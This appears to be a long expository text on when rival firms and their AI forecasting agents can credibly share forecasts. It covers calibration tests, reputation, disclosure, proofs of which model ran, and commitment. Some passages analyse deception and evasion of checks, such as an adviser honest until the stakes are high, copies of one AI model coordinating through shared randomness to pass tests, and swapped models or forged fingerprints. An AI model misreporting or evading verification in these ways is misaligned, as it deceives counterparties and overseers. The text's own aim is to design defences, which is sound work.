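A calibrated forecaster can also mislead B selectively. Suppose A knows that demand is weak in 30 cities and strong in 70, and B enters a city only if the probability of strong demand is above 50 percent. A reports 50 percent for all 30 weak cities and for 30 of the strong ones, and 100 percent for the other 40. Half of the cities rated 50 percent turn out strong, so the reports are calibrated. But B stays out of 60 cities instead of only the 30 weak ones.

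### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster doesn't need information to be calibrated. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) explain their earlier proof that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can give calibrated forecasts of rain, whatever the weather does.

The forecaster has to randomise. If it followed a fixed rule, an adversary who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise, and the forecasts would always be badly wrong. The proof treats forecasting as a zero-sum game against this adversary:

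1. The forecaster chooses from a fixed list of probabilities, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. It loses more the further its forecasts are from the observed frequencies.
2. Suppose the adversary had to announce its plan first, including any randomising. The forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest number on the list. Over a long period, it would be almost perfectly calibrated.
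3. By the minimax theorem, a player in a finite zero-sum game has a single randomised strategy that does as well against every plan as the player could guarantee by hearing the plan first. The forecaster can therefore be almost perfectly calibrated without hearing the plan.

More demanding tests have the same problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts. If such a test almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can almost always pass it too. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because choosing at random among such tests produces another test of the same kind.

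Some tests can still screen out ignorant forecasters. Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a task whose difficulty much encryption depends on. Stewart shows that testing usually works if the tester starts with some beliefs about how events come about and accepts that a real expert will occasionally fail. B probably has such beliefs about its own market.

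When rivals A and B exchange forecasts, B risks a bad trade because A's calibrated record doesn't guarantee that B will get any information back.

### Testing two forecasters against each other

Comparing forecasters is much easier than judging one alone. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes checking each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of reports. Suppose one forecaster often gives a 40 percent chance that unemployment will rise when another gives 30 percent. The true frequency on those occasions can't be both 40 and 30 percent, so at least one forecaster will eventually fail the test.

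Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes this test whatever the others do. When such a forecaster is present, an ignorant one fails in all but a small set of possible worlds. ("Small" has a technical meaning here and doesn't mean improbable.)

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, use a simpler comparison. Multiply together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and trust the one with the larger product. Suppose A always reports 0.5, while C correctly gives some events a probability of 0.9 and others 0.1. If C's more likely outcome occurs in 18 of 20 events, C's product is larger than A's by a factor of

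(0.9/0.5)¹⁸ × (0.1/0.5)² ≈ 1,570

This method exposes the empty forecasts that passed the calibration test, and the time it needs doesn't depend on how the ignorant forecaster behaves.

Both methods need someone who knows the truth. According to Foster and Vohra, if none of the forecasters knows it, each can still produce false forecasts that pass such a comparison. When A's forecast comes from its own order book, B is unlikely to find a second forecaster with the same information.

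A comparison also measures who is better informed rather than who is honest. If A believes 0.9 and reports 0.8, it will still easily beat a forecaster that always reports 0.5. The comparison is reliable only if the forecasters don't coordinate. Feinberg and Stewart point out that ignorant forecasters who can coordinate their random choices could pass by acting as a single forecaster. Two copies of the same AI model might do this without exchanging a message, if they drew their random choices from the same source.

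### When losing future exchange deters a lie

Suppose A and B exchange forecasts every period. Honest exchange is worth v more per period to A than no exchange. In one period, A can gain g by lying. B detects the lie with probability q and, if it does, never exchanges forecasts with A again.

A values a payoff one period from now at δ times the same payoff today. This *discount factor* reflects both interest and the chance that the relationship ends for some other reason. The exchange that A stands to lose is worth

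δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

so A does best by being honest if

g ≤ qδv/(1 − δ)

With g = 9, v = 1 and δ = 0.95, future exchange is worth 19, so q must be at least 9/19, or about 0.47. With δ = 0.9, future exchange is worth 9, so B would have to detect every lie.

The original two-firm example can't satisfy this condition, because honest exchange costs A 125 per period and A would be better off if the exchange ended. In the version where the firms set prices, A gains 175 on average from honest exchange and can gain 900 by claiming that a weak market is strong. B discovers the lie as soon as it sees its own sales, so q is 1, and the condition holds if δ is at least 0.84. Reputation can therefore keep A honest when both firms benefit from sharing the truth, but it can't make A share information when A gains more by keeping it secret.

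The condition also assumes that B never accuses an honest forecaster. If B wrongly ends the exchange with probability f each period, honesty becomes less attractive, because A may lose the exchange anyway. The condition becomes

g ≤ (q − f) × δv/[1 − δ(1 − f)]

With the same g, v and δ as before, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent raises the required detection rate from 47 to 57 percent, and a rate of 5 percent raises it to 97 percent. B could reduce the damage from false alarms by suspending the exchange for a while instead of ending it, but this also reduces the penalty for real lies.

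Small lies are especially hard to deter. Suppose A reports 50 percent whenever it believes 70, and B checks the record after every 37 reports. B then catches A 80 percent of the time and wrongly accuses an honest forecaster 5 percent of the time. With δ = 0.95, a loss that begins 37 periods from now counts only 15 percent as much as one that begins now. A gains by shading every report if this brings in more than about 13 percent of v each period.

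If both systems know which report will be the last, A has nothing to lose by lying in it, so B won't believe it. A then has nothing to lose by lying in the report before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier report. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that a little uncertainty about a player's payoffs can prevent this. If B thinks there is a small chance that A prefers to be honest, A may have a reason to report honestly until near the end.

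In a laboratory experiment, Cooper, Hamman and Weber found that people protected their credibility. A leader with private information about an investment could recommend it to followers, and the leader often benefited more than the followers when they invested. Leaders chose not to make some recommendations that might have been profitable for them, and followers were then more likely to take their later advice.

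### Honest until the stakes are high

An adviser may build a good record so that a later lie will be believed. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a listener who doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy and can judge only by what the adviser does. An enemy may give accurate advice for some time before it takes advantage of the trust it has earned.

Suppose A sends B two reports, and A may be B's friend or enemy. B initially thinks A is more likely to be a friend, and discovers the truth after each report. An enemy gains the amount at stake if it misleads B, loses that amount if B acts on the truth, and gets nothing if B ignores the report. If 10 is at stake in the first report and 25 in the second, an enemy that lies at once gains 10 and then nothing, because B stops listening. An enemy that tells the truth first and then lies does better, because it loses 10 and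 then gains 25, for a total of 15.

In this example, an enemy adviser does better to wait before lying whenever the stake more than doubles from one report to the next. If a far larger decision is coming, an enemy would also report accurately on small matters, so B learns nothing about an adviser's motives from those reports. B can protect itself by raising the stakes slowly. If they never double between reports, an enemy does best by lying the first time, when B has the least to lose.

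With probabilistic forecasts, one lie may not be enough to expose an enemy. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extended Sobel's model to advisers whose information is sometimes wrong, and found that they can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. A lie does less damage to an enemy's reputation when honest forecasts are less reliable. Suppose B is 90 percent sure that A is a friend, a friend's forecasts are right 60 percent of the time, and an enemy reverses every forecast. One wrong forecast lowers B's confidence only to 86 percent. If a friend's forecasts were right 80 percent of the time, it would lower B's confidence to 69 percent.

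Patience doesn't necessarily make A fully honest. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) considers a patient sender facing a series of receivers who don't know how much it dislikes lying. If the greatest dislike they consider possible is close to the benefit of a lie, the sender's best equilibrium payoff approaches what it could earn by committing in advance to the most profitable mixture of true and false messages. The reports about the 100 cities were a mixture of this kind, and a reputation can make A credible enough for one to work.

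*A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) examines when a patient player can be sure of profiting from a reputation for keeping its word. The result requires others to believe that an honest player might make any of the possible announcements. If they thought an honest player would never make a certain announcement, they could treat it as evidence of dishonesty, even from a player that had always told the truth.

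A rival may also want to seem uninformed. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may have secret information about a target. By not using it for a while, the spy appears ignorant and encourages the target to act more openly. B might likewise ignore A's useful forecasts at first so that A keeps supplying them.

### When reputation makes honest forecasters lie

Wanting to be trusted can distort even a well-meaning forecaster's reports. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who wants the decision-maker to choose well but worries about looking biased.

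Suppose B hires a forecasting service that may secretly favour A. An honest service wants B's estimate to be accurate, while a biased one always reports weak demand to make B sell less. B considers the two equally likely. Demand is strong or weak with equal probability, and the service's evidence is right 75 percent of the time. If an honest service always reports its evidence, B updates its opinion as follows:

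| Report | Actual demand | Chance that the service is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong or weak | 100% |
| Weak | Weak | 43% |
| Weak | Strong | 20% |

An honest service that reports weak demand loses credibility even when the report turns out to be right. If it falsely reports strong demand instead, B will trust it completely next time. In this example, lying becomes worthwhile when the later decision matters more than about 12 times as much as the current one.

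Morris proves that B learns nothing from the current report when the future matters enough. As honest services avoid saying "weak" more often, the word becomes more suspicious and a biased service gains less by using it. Eventually neither kind of service sends messages that depend on its evidence. A longer relationship doesn't reliably solve the problem. Morris gives an example in which the interaction repeats forever and no informative equilibrium exists, however patient the honest adviser is.

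This happens because the biased adviser always favours the same answer. If that adviser instead wanted B to be wrong in either direction, like Sobel's enemy, an honest adviser would have no reason to avoid any particular message. Morris also notes that an adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is easier to distinguish from a biased one. An AI system that never states a false probability would have this advantage if B could be sure it was dealing with such a system.

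A forecaster with no bias can still lie to look competent. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who wants others to think its information is good. In the simplest case, there are two possible outcomes, such as strong and weak demand, and the expert's evidence is right with probability a, averaged over the levels of ability it might have. The expert can report its evidence honestly in equilibrium only if the probability everyone initially gives to strong demand is between 1 − a and a.

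Suppose a is 75 percent and everyone initially thinks strong demand is 85 percent likely. If the expert's evidence points to weak demand, the chance of strong demand is still 65 percent. The expert is more likely to look right if it reports strong demand, so it hides its evidence. Listeners understand this and learn nothing from the report. B then can't get the reports it most needs, those that contradict what everyone expects.

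Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is almost never an equilibrium when the evidence can take a continuous range of values. In their main examples, experts are tempted to move their reports toward what people already expect, because an extreme forecast may suggest poor information. The temptation reverses if experts know their own ability and listeners expect honest reports, because able experts tend to have more extreme beliefs and others exaggerate to resemble them. In equilibrium, listeners allow for these temptations, and experts can convey only part of what they know, such as whether a quantity is above or below average.

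*Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) finds that two experts can both share everything they know, even when they care about how they compare, if their reputations start out equal. An expert that starts ahead may prefer to make the comparison harder.

### Weighting forecasters by past accuracy

B can avoid these problems with perceived ability by announcing a fixed rule for how much influence each forecaster will have. Many systems that combine forecasts give each forecaster a weight and, after every event, multiply it by a number that depends on the forecast and the outcome. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies what happens when the forecasters care about their weights.

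A forecaster maximises its expected weight by reporting honestly if and only if the multiplier is a proper score. A multiplier based on the squared error therefore rewards honest forecasts, while one based on the absolute error rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty, as payments based on the absolute error do.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers simulated ten forecasters predicting a long series of coin tosses. The forecasters had better information at some times than at others. After 200,000 tosses, systems that used proper scores had losses only about 0.3 percent higher than the best forecaster's. The usual system, based on absolute error, had losses 14 percent higher, because the forecasters exaggerated.

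Keeping forecasters honest weakens the accuracy a system can guarantee in the worst case. When the system is judged by absolute error and the forecasters are honest, randomised methods can do almost as well as the best forecaster over a long period. If the forecasters care about their weights, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no method in a broad class can guarantee this. Their best randomised method guarantees a loss of at most 2.62 times the best forecaster's.

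They also prove that a group can't increase its total expected weight by lying if each member's expectation is calculated from its own original belief. But forecasters who share their beliefs and then all report the average can still raise their combined weight whatever the outcome, as they can with Brier payments.

The forecasters in this model want influence for its own sake, but A wants it in order to change what B does, and a larger weight makes each of A's lies more effective. A proper weighting rule doesn't remove this incentive to lie. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention a mild version of the problem in consumer weather forecasting, where forecasters have reported a 5 percent chance of rain as 25 percent because people dislike unexpected rain.

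### Demand forecasts in supply chains

Manufacturers and their suppliers have long dealt with forecasts from a party that has interests besides accuracy. They disagree about who should bear the risk of unsold goods, though they aren't competitors. A manufacturer tells its supplier how much it expects to buy, and the supplier has to build capacity before receiving a firm order.

Suppose a supplier can build capacity for 100 or 200 units. It pays $4 per unit of capacity and earns $10 per unit sold, and the manufacturer makes $5 on every unit it buys. The manufacturer believes it has a 30 percent chance of needing 200 units and will otherwise need 100. If it reports this honestly, the supplier builds for 100, because the extra capacity would cost $400 and bring in only $300 on average. If the manufacturer claims a 50 percent chance and the supplier believes it, the supplier builds for 200. If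 the chance is really 30 percent, the lie gains the manufacturer $150 on average and loses the supplier $100.

Suppliers respond by discounting the forecasts they receive. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (2003), Cohen, Ho and colleagues examined forecasts, purchase orders and deliveries at a company that made equipment for chip factories. Customers sent it "soft orders", which they could change or cancel, and the company had to decide when to start work. The researchers inferred from its decisions that it acted as if a cancelled order cost about twice as much as a delay, and holding unfinished goods about three times as much. It therefore started late, and the forecasts did less to speed up deliveries than they could have. These figures measure the supplier's caution and don't show how often customers lied.

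*Information Sharing in a Long-Term Supply Chain Relationship* (Ren, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) models a customer that inflates its forecast if it deals with the supplier only once. In a long relationship, the supplier can compare forecasts with orders over several periods and stop trusting a customer whose record is too poor. Honest sharing can then be an equilibrium if both sides are patient enough. Reviewing several periods together reduces the risk that the supplier punishes a customer for one unlucky forecast, but the review comes later, so patience matters more.

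Some people share useful forecasts even without a reputation to protect. Özer, Zheng and Chen tested this in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (2011). Participants played either a manufacturer with private information about demand or a supplier that had to choose its capacity. The experiment compared low and high capacity costs, and low and high demand uncertainty. Standard theory predicts babbling, meaning reports that carry no information. Instead, as in other cheap-talk experiments, the manufacturers' reports were partly truthful and suppliers used them. The researchers attribute this to differing degrees of trust and trustworthiness. A supplier can't assume that AI agents will be as candid.

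### Whose reputation is it?

Unlike a human forecaster, who has one career and one name, an AI model can run as thousands of copies for different principals, and any of those principals can replace it overnight. B therefore has to decide whether a track record belongs to the model, to the principal or to both together.

Copies of a model can solve the problem of short records. A forecaster that makes four forecasts a year needs 154 years to produce 616 outcomes, but a thousand copies forecasting different events could produce them in one season. This pooled record applies to A's copy only if A's instructions, data and incentives are similar to those of the other principals. A model that forecasts rainfall honestly may still skew the demand forecasts it gives a competitor if its principal tells it to.

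A pooled record can also hide one firm's false forecasts. Suppose 100 firms use the same model and all report 50 percent. The forecasts are accurate for 99 of them, but firm A's events are 70 percent likely. The average error across all the firms is only 0.2 percentage points. B would need about 386,000 pooled outcomes, or 3,860 per firm, to detect the error, but only 37 outcomes if it looked at A's record alone. B should therefore keep a separate record for each principal, even when several use the same model.

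Copies make it easy to create an impressive record by luck. Anyone can start 1,024 forecasters that together give every possible series of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. One of them will be right every time, and its owner can delete the rest. To guard against this, B can ignore any record that A didn't identify in advance as its own.

Frequent replacement weakens a model's incentive to forecast honestly because the model has less future exchange to lose. Suppose a reputation belongs to one version of a model, and A replaces the model with probability 0.25 each quarter. The effective discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. Future exchange is then worth only 2.5 times its value per period, so even certain detection would not deter a lie worth 9. If the reputation belongs to A and survives the change of model, the discount factor stays at 0.95, and a detection rate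 of 47 percent is again enough to deter the lie.

A new model may be less accurate than the old one even if A's incentives haven't changed. B could keep its opinion of A's motives but judge the new model's accuracy from scratch. A could also change models without telling B, so that a less honest system benefits from the old model's good record. B can rule this out only by verifying which model produced each report.

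Pseudonyms weaken the penalty further. If B trusts every newcomer at once, a forecaster can lie, abandon its name and return the next day. B can prevent this by making newcomers wait before it exchanges forecasts with them. With g = 9, v = 1 and δ = 0.95, a wait of 13 periods is long enough if B detects every lie. If B detects only half of all lies, the wait has to be 58 periods. Honest newcomers have to wait just as long, and many might decide the exchange isn't worth it. Agents in an open online market can escape a bad record by changing names more easily than established companies such as A and B can.

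A principal may care greatly about next year's exchange while its AI agent tries only to get the best result on the current task. The agent's discount factor is then effectively zero, so the threat of losing future exchange won't influence it unless the principal's instructions or the agent's training make it count. A developer with many customers has more to lose from a scandal than any one customer does, but it may not know what customers tell their copies of its model to report. The penalty for a lie therefore has to fall on whoever can change the agent's behaviour, which will often be the principal.

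## Checkable evidence and binding commitments

A lie damages A's reputation only after B has acted on it. B is safer if A backs its report with evidence that B can check before acting, or if A binds itself to a way of reporting before it knows what the news will be.

### The unravelling argument

Suppose A can show B its order book or keep it private, but can't forge it. Grossman and Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a sender in this position ends up revealing everything, because the listener assumes a silent sender is hiding whatever it would least like to admit. Economists call this *unravelling*.

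We can see the steps by adding a middle level of demand to the two-firm example, so that a is 60, 90 or 120 with equal probability. A wants B to expect weak demand, so A would like to prove that demand is weak.

1. Suppose A never shows its orders. B plans for the average of 90 and sells 30 units. When demand is weak, A earns 225, but it would earn 400 if it proved this to B, so it shows its orders.
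2. Silence now means that demand is middling or strong. B plans for 105 and sells 35 units. When demand is middling, A earns 756 by staying silent and 900 by showing its orders, so it shows them.
3. Silence now means that demand is strong, and B sells 40 units, just as it would if it had seen the orders.

A earns 967 on average this way, compared with 1,050 if it never showed its orders. It would like to promise never to show them, but whenever demand is weak it gains by breaking the promise. Checkable evidence lets A convince B of the truth, which cheap talk couldn't do, but it also leaves A unable to keep the truth from B.

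*Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) studies this kind of disclosure among parties, such as competing firms, that can make certifiable statements about what they know before playing a game against each other. The paper gives sufficient conditions for all of them to reveal everything, and examples where they don't. What silence implies depends on the market. If A and B compete on price, A wants B to expect strong demand, so B should take A's silence to mean that demand is weak. B therefore has to know which way A would like to mislead it. If they compete on quantity, A would normally want B to expect weak demand, but it might want the opposite if it hopes to sell its business to B. If B doesn't know whether A has that hope, it can't tell what A's silence is hiding.

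### Where unravelling stops

B must also know that A has evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. Economists associate this work with the explanation that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. In the earlier market with only weak and strong demand, suppose A always knows which it is but has documents to prove it only three times in four. B hears nothing when demand is strong, and also when demand is weak and A has no documents. After silence, B puts the chance of strong demand at 80 percent and sells 36 units. In a strong market, A then earns 1,764 instead of 1,600. In a weak market without documents, it earns 144 instead of 400, although it has hidden nothing. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, presents a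 model in which firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information.

The cost of disclosure must also be low. B can identify A's customers from an order book and might use it to win them over. In the two-level market with documents always available, A shows weak orders if this costs it less than 175, and hides them if it costs more than 300, even though B then reads silence less favourably than A would like. Between those figures there are two equilibria. If B expects A to show weak orders, silence would harm A enough that it shows them, and if B doesn't expect it, A keeps them private. Verrecchia's 1983 model has a similar threshold. Richarson (2001) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure* that a higher fixed cost means news has to be better before a firm will disclose it, while more precise information lowers the threshold because withholding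 it does the firm more harm.

Genuine evidence can still mislead if A chooses which pieces to show. Suppose A commissions customer surveys that each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly pointing to weak demand when demand is strong. If A runs ten independent surveys in a strong market, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one points to weak demand, and A can show B only that one. Requiring A to register each survey before running it guards against this, because B will then notice any missing results.

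Finally, B has to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either disclosed it or said nothing. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. In theory, receivers should have guessed 1 whenever they heard nothing. Senders disclosed nearly all the highest numbers but hid some of the middling ones, which earned them more because receivers guessed too high after silence. Receivers improved when they learned the right answer after every round, and senders then moved towards disclosing all but the lowest numbers. Receivers improved much more slowly when feedback was delayed or only aggregate, and a competitor that gets one disclosure a season would learn slowly too.

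### Evidence for a forecast and the forecast itself

Suppose A has signed orders for 400 units in March, up from 300 a year earlier. Its forecaster puts the chance of a strong season at 80 percent because it expects the increase to last. Another competent forecaster might say 60 percent because it thinks customers were only ordering early. A could therefore show B its genuine orders, report 60 percent instead of 80, and still look reasonable.

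B can ignore A's forecast and make its own estimate from the orders. B loses little by doing so if its forecaster is as good as A's, which is likely if the two firms rent similar models. It loses more if A's forecast also rests on unrecorded information, such as a sales manager's impression of a customer. Orders are also more sensitive than a forecast, so sharing them brings back the problem that disclosure can harm the firm that shares.

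### Sealed forecasts and signatures

Cryptography can replace trust in some parts of an exchange. A *hash function* turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that matches it. A can send B the hash of its forecast now and the forecast itself later, and B can confirm that A hasn't changed it. A needs to add random characters to the forecast before hashing it, because otherwise B could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

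If both firms exchange hashes before they open anything, neither can adjust its forecast to the other's, as the wagers between forecasters required, though either can still seal a false forecast. A might also refuse to open its forecast after seeing B's, so each firm may have to put down a deposit that it loses by refusing. Or A might send hashes of several forecasts and open only the most flattering, unless the rules allow only one per event.

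A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular file. If customers sign their orders, A can't invent orders from them, although a friendly customer could sign one and cancel it later. If A signs its forecast, it can't later deny having sent it, but the signature doesn't show which model produced the forecast or what A told the model to do.

### Proving which model ran

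The company that runs a model can change it without the user noticing. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists some possible changes, including a smaller model, less reasoning, and different standing instructions (the *system prompt*). If the company makes such changes only occasionally, users can't detect them from the visible text.

One way to check is to run the model again, but tiny rounding differences between computers can change its answer. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the checker uses the provider's random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. More than 98 percent of the words and word fragments then match exactly, and 300 of them are enough to distinguish the full model almost perfectly from a heavily compressed copy. The checker needs the input and its own trusted copy of the model. If anyone can download the model, B could run the check itself, but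 A would have to show B its private data. To avoid that, both would have to trust an outside checker.

Other methods record a fingerprint of the model's internal activity. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some of these fingerprints show only that the model could have processed a text, not that it wrote the text. A provider could write any answer, run it through the model and get a perfect fingerprint. In the two-firm example, A could type "20 percent" itself and pass this check.

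*Zero-knowledge proofs* let A prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the model. They have been extremely slow. For one system and a model with 13 billion parameters, Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 word fragments, after 23 days of preparation. Newer schemes are much lighter:

- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a 388-second proof for a smaller model with a method that needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the whole run. In exchange, the faster method relies on an assumption about how reliably a checker can tell different runs apart.
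- Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, attach a tag that reveals tampering and adds less than 1 percent to the provider's running time.

B still has to know what such a proof covers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) distinguishes whether A could prove a false statement from whether the statement describes the intended model. Its proofs cover a standardised replay of the model and aren't evidence that the original run took place. *FlashProve-Next* proves that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine carried it out. A could therefore prove that an approved model gives strong demand a 20 percent chance on certain inputs, while planning its own production with a different forecaster.

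### Slanted inputs

Even a perfect proof shows only that a certain model produced a certain report from a certain input. A secret input may include an instruction to report 20 percent regardless of the evidence. A and B can prevent this by agreeing on the instructions in advance and requiring A to prove that it used them.

A can also mislead the model by leaving documents out. It might supply only the orders from its weakest region, and the model would then honestly report that demand looks weak. Customers' signatures would stop A from adding false orders, but they wouldn't show which orders A had left out.

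A third method is for A to run the model many times and submit the lowest answer with a valid proof. If answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the lowest of 20 runs will typically be about nine points below the average. To prevent this, A should first commit to its input, and the two firms should then choose the random seed together, for example by adding numbers that each has sealed beforehand.

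A and B could also run one model jointly, either on hardware that neither controls or through *secure multi-party computation*, which lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing each other that data. Neither could then edit the answer or secretly change the instructions, but each would still choose what data to enter. As with the referee that published an average, A could enter false data to make the result mislead B, then correct the result for itself.

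### Committing to a reporting policy

Before the evidence arrives, A might bind itself to a rule for turning evidence into reports, instead of proving each report. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of these 60 defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge can't do better by ignoring the investigation, even knowing exactly how it works.

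Without the commitment, the prosecutor would claim that all 100 were guilty, and the judge would learn nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or hide a result after seeing it. In cheap talk, A chooses its message after learning the truth, whereas here it chooses the rule beforehand and B knows the rule. That makes A's reports credible, but A will choose a rule that serves its own interests.

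In the two-firm example, A would choose to say nothing. Let m be the probability that B gives strong demand after hearing a report. If B's estimate is correct on average, A expects to earn

400 + 1,700m − 500m²

This curve bends downward, so A loses by moving B's estimate away from 0.5 in either direction. Full honesty moves the estimate to 0 or 1, so A loses 125 on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that senders always do best by revealing nothing when their payoff curve bends downward and by revealing everything when it bends upward. A commitment can therefore leave B less informed than unravelling would, because it lets A keep a promise of silence that it would otherwise break.

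In the version where the firms set prices, A's expected earnings are

1,600 + 4,100m + 700m²

This curve bends upward, so A would commit to full honesty. Commitment solves the problem when rivals want to exchange the truth but each would lie once trusted, but it gives A no reason to share information it would rather keep.

A sender with evidence may not need to commit to a policy. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines senders who don't prefer the listener to know everything, such as workers whose employer would use the information to pay them no more than necessary. It shows that, under certain conditions, these senders can get virtually the same payoffs by disclosing evidence as by committing to a policy, although some equilibria leave them worse off than if they had no evidence to disclose.

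Committing to one test doesn't stop A from running others. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) compares this with drug companies, which register some trials in advance but have sometimes concealed unfavourable results from later ones. Suppose A sells a component that B initially thinks has a one-half chance of being reliable. B orders nothing if it puts the chance below one third, two units if between one third and two thirds, and three units if higher. A's best public test is equally likely to move B's estimate to one third or two thirds. If B breaks ties in A's favour, it orders two units in the first case and three in the second, an average of 2.5.

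When the estimate falls to one third, though, A could secretly run a conclusive test and show B the result only if the component is reliable. If B is unsure enough about how many extra tests A can run, B's suspicion that A is hiding a result keeps A from averaging 2.5 in any equilibrium. If B knows the maximum number, A can prove that it has hidden nothing by running that many uninformative tests and showing B every result. But a company can rerun an AI forecaster privately at little cost, so B will rarely know the maximum. The prosecutor doesn't have this problem, because the judge already convicts everyone the investigation points to and is certain that the others are innocent, so further evidence can't win another conviction.

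### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

A may be willing to reveal what it knows only if B promises not to use it in a certain way. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could prevent a war by proving that its army is strong. To do so, it would have to admit inspectors, who would also discover a weak point in its defences. If it fears an attack there, it may keep the inspectors out, and war follows. It could safely admit them if its rival had first bound itself not to attack the weak point.

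In their model, each side chooses a program that acts for it. The model assumes that:

- Each program is binding, and what it does and reveals can depend on the other side's program.
- Each side can hide its private information but can't falsify it.
- Both sides start with the same probabilities and trust a shared source of random numbers.

Each program reveals its side's information and carries out an agreed plan if the other program is the agreed one. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the other did its worst. These include efficient outcomes, where neither side could gain without the other losing. Honesty needs no separate reward because the revealed information comes with proof, which rules out lies.

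Requiring an exact match is fragile, since two programs written with the same intentions might differ by one line. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that each simulate the other to predict what it will do. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without checking. If that chance is 1 percent, a side can gain at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game by departing from the plan.

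A conditional deal could make sharing profitable in the original two-firm example. Suppose that before A learns how strong demand is, it agrees to prove what it learns to B, and B's program commits to sell 34 units if demand is strong and 18 if it is weak. A then earns 1,145 on average, up from 1,125 without sharing, and B earns 920, up from 900. But customers are 50 worse off than without sharing, and the firms have agreed on how much to sell, which competition authorities would probably treat as a cartel. The theorem concerns only the players' payoffs, so an outcome that is efficient for A and B may be bad for everyone else.

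B must also be able to confirm that the program it has read controls A. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different systems may implement commitments incompatibly. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that the code might expose the private information it is supposed to protect. They suggest placing copies of both agents in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but send out only the agreed decisions and disclosures. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency, and that independently trained neural networks might be unable to understand each other's commitments.

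### Delegating to an honest forecaster

A could make a simpler commitment by handing its reporting to an AI model trained never to state a probability it doesn't believe. B wouldn't have to read the model's code or work out A's incentives each time. If B could also confirm that the model had seen A's data, the forecast would become checkable evidence, and unravelling would apply to it. A could tell the model to stay silent, but B would then infer that the forecast was one A wanted to hide.

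But A could still swap the model. Suppose B is 90 percent sure that A hasn't, and thinks any replacement would always report weak demand. After a report of weak demand, B puts the chance of strong demand at 9 percent and sells about 22 units. If A has swapped the model and demand is strong, A earns 2,410 instead of 1,600. A gains more when B is more confident that the model is unchanged. If B were only 50 percent sure, A would earn 2,178.

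Proof of which model ran can rule out A simply swapping in another model, if it identifies the exact version. It doesn't show that this version is honest, so someone B trusts has to test it. The proof must also cover the instructions, since A might otherwise tell the model to play a character in a story who expects weak demand. A must also be unable to edit the report before it reaches B.

Selective data are harder to rule out, since an honest model given only A's worst orders will still mislead B. A and B could agree that the model that sends forecasts to B must also set A's production. A would then have to damage its own plans to mislead B with bad data. But B would need to verify that A's factories follow the model, and few companies would let a competitor inspect their operations that closely.

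## How AI agents report to rivals in experiments

Delegating reporting to an honest model works only if the model stays honest when a false report would help its principal. In 2026, several research groups tested how current models treat agents whose interests differ from their own. Most of these experiments concern facts, advice or promises rather than forecasts, and the results vary widely across settings.

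### Models in the Crawford–Sobel game

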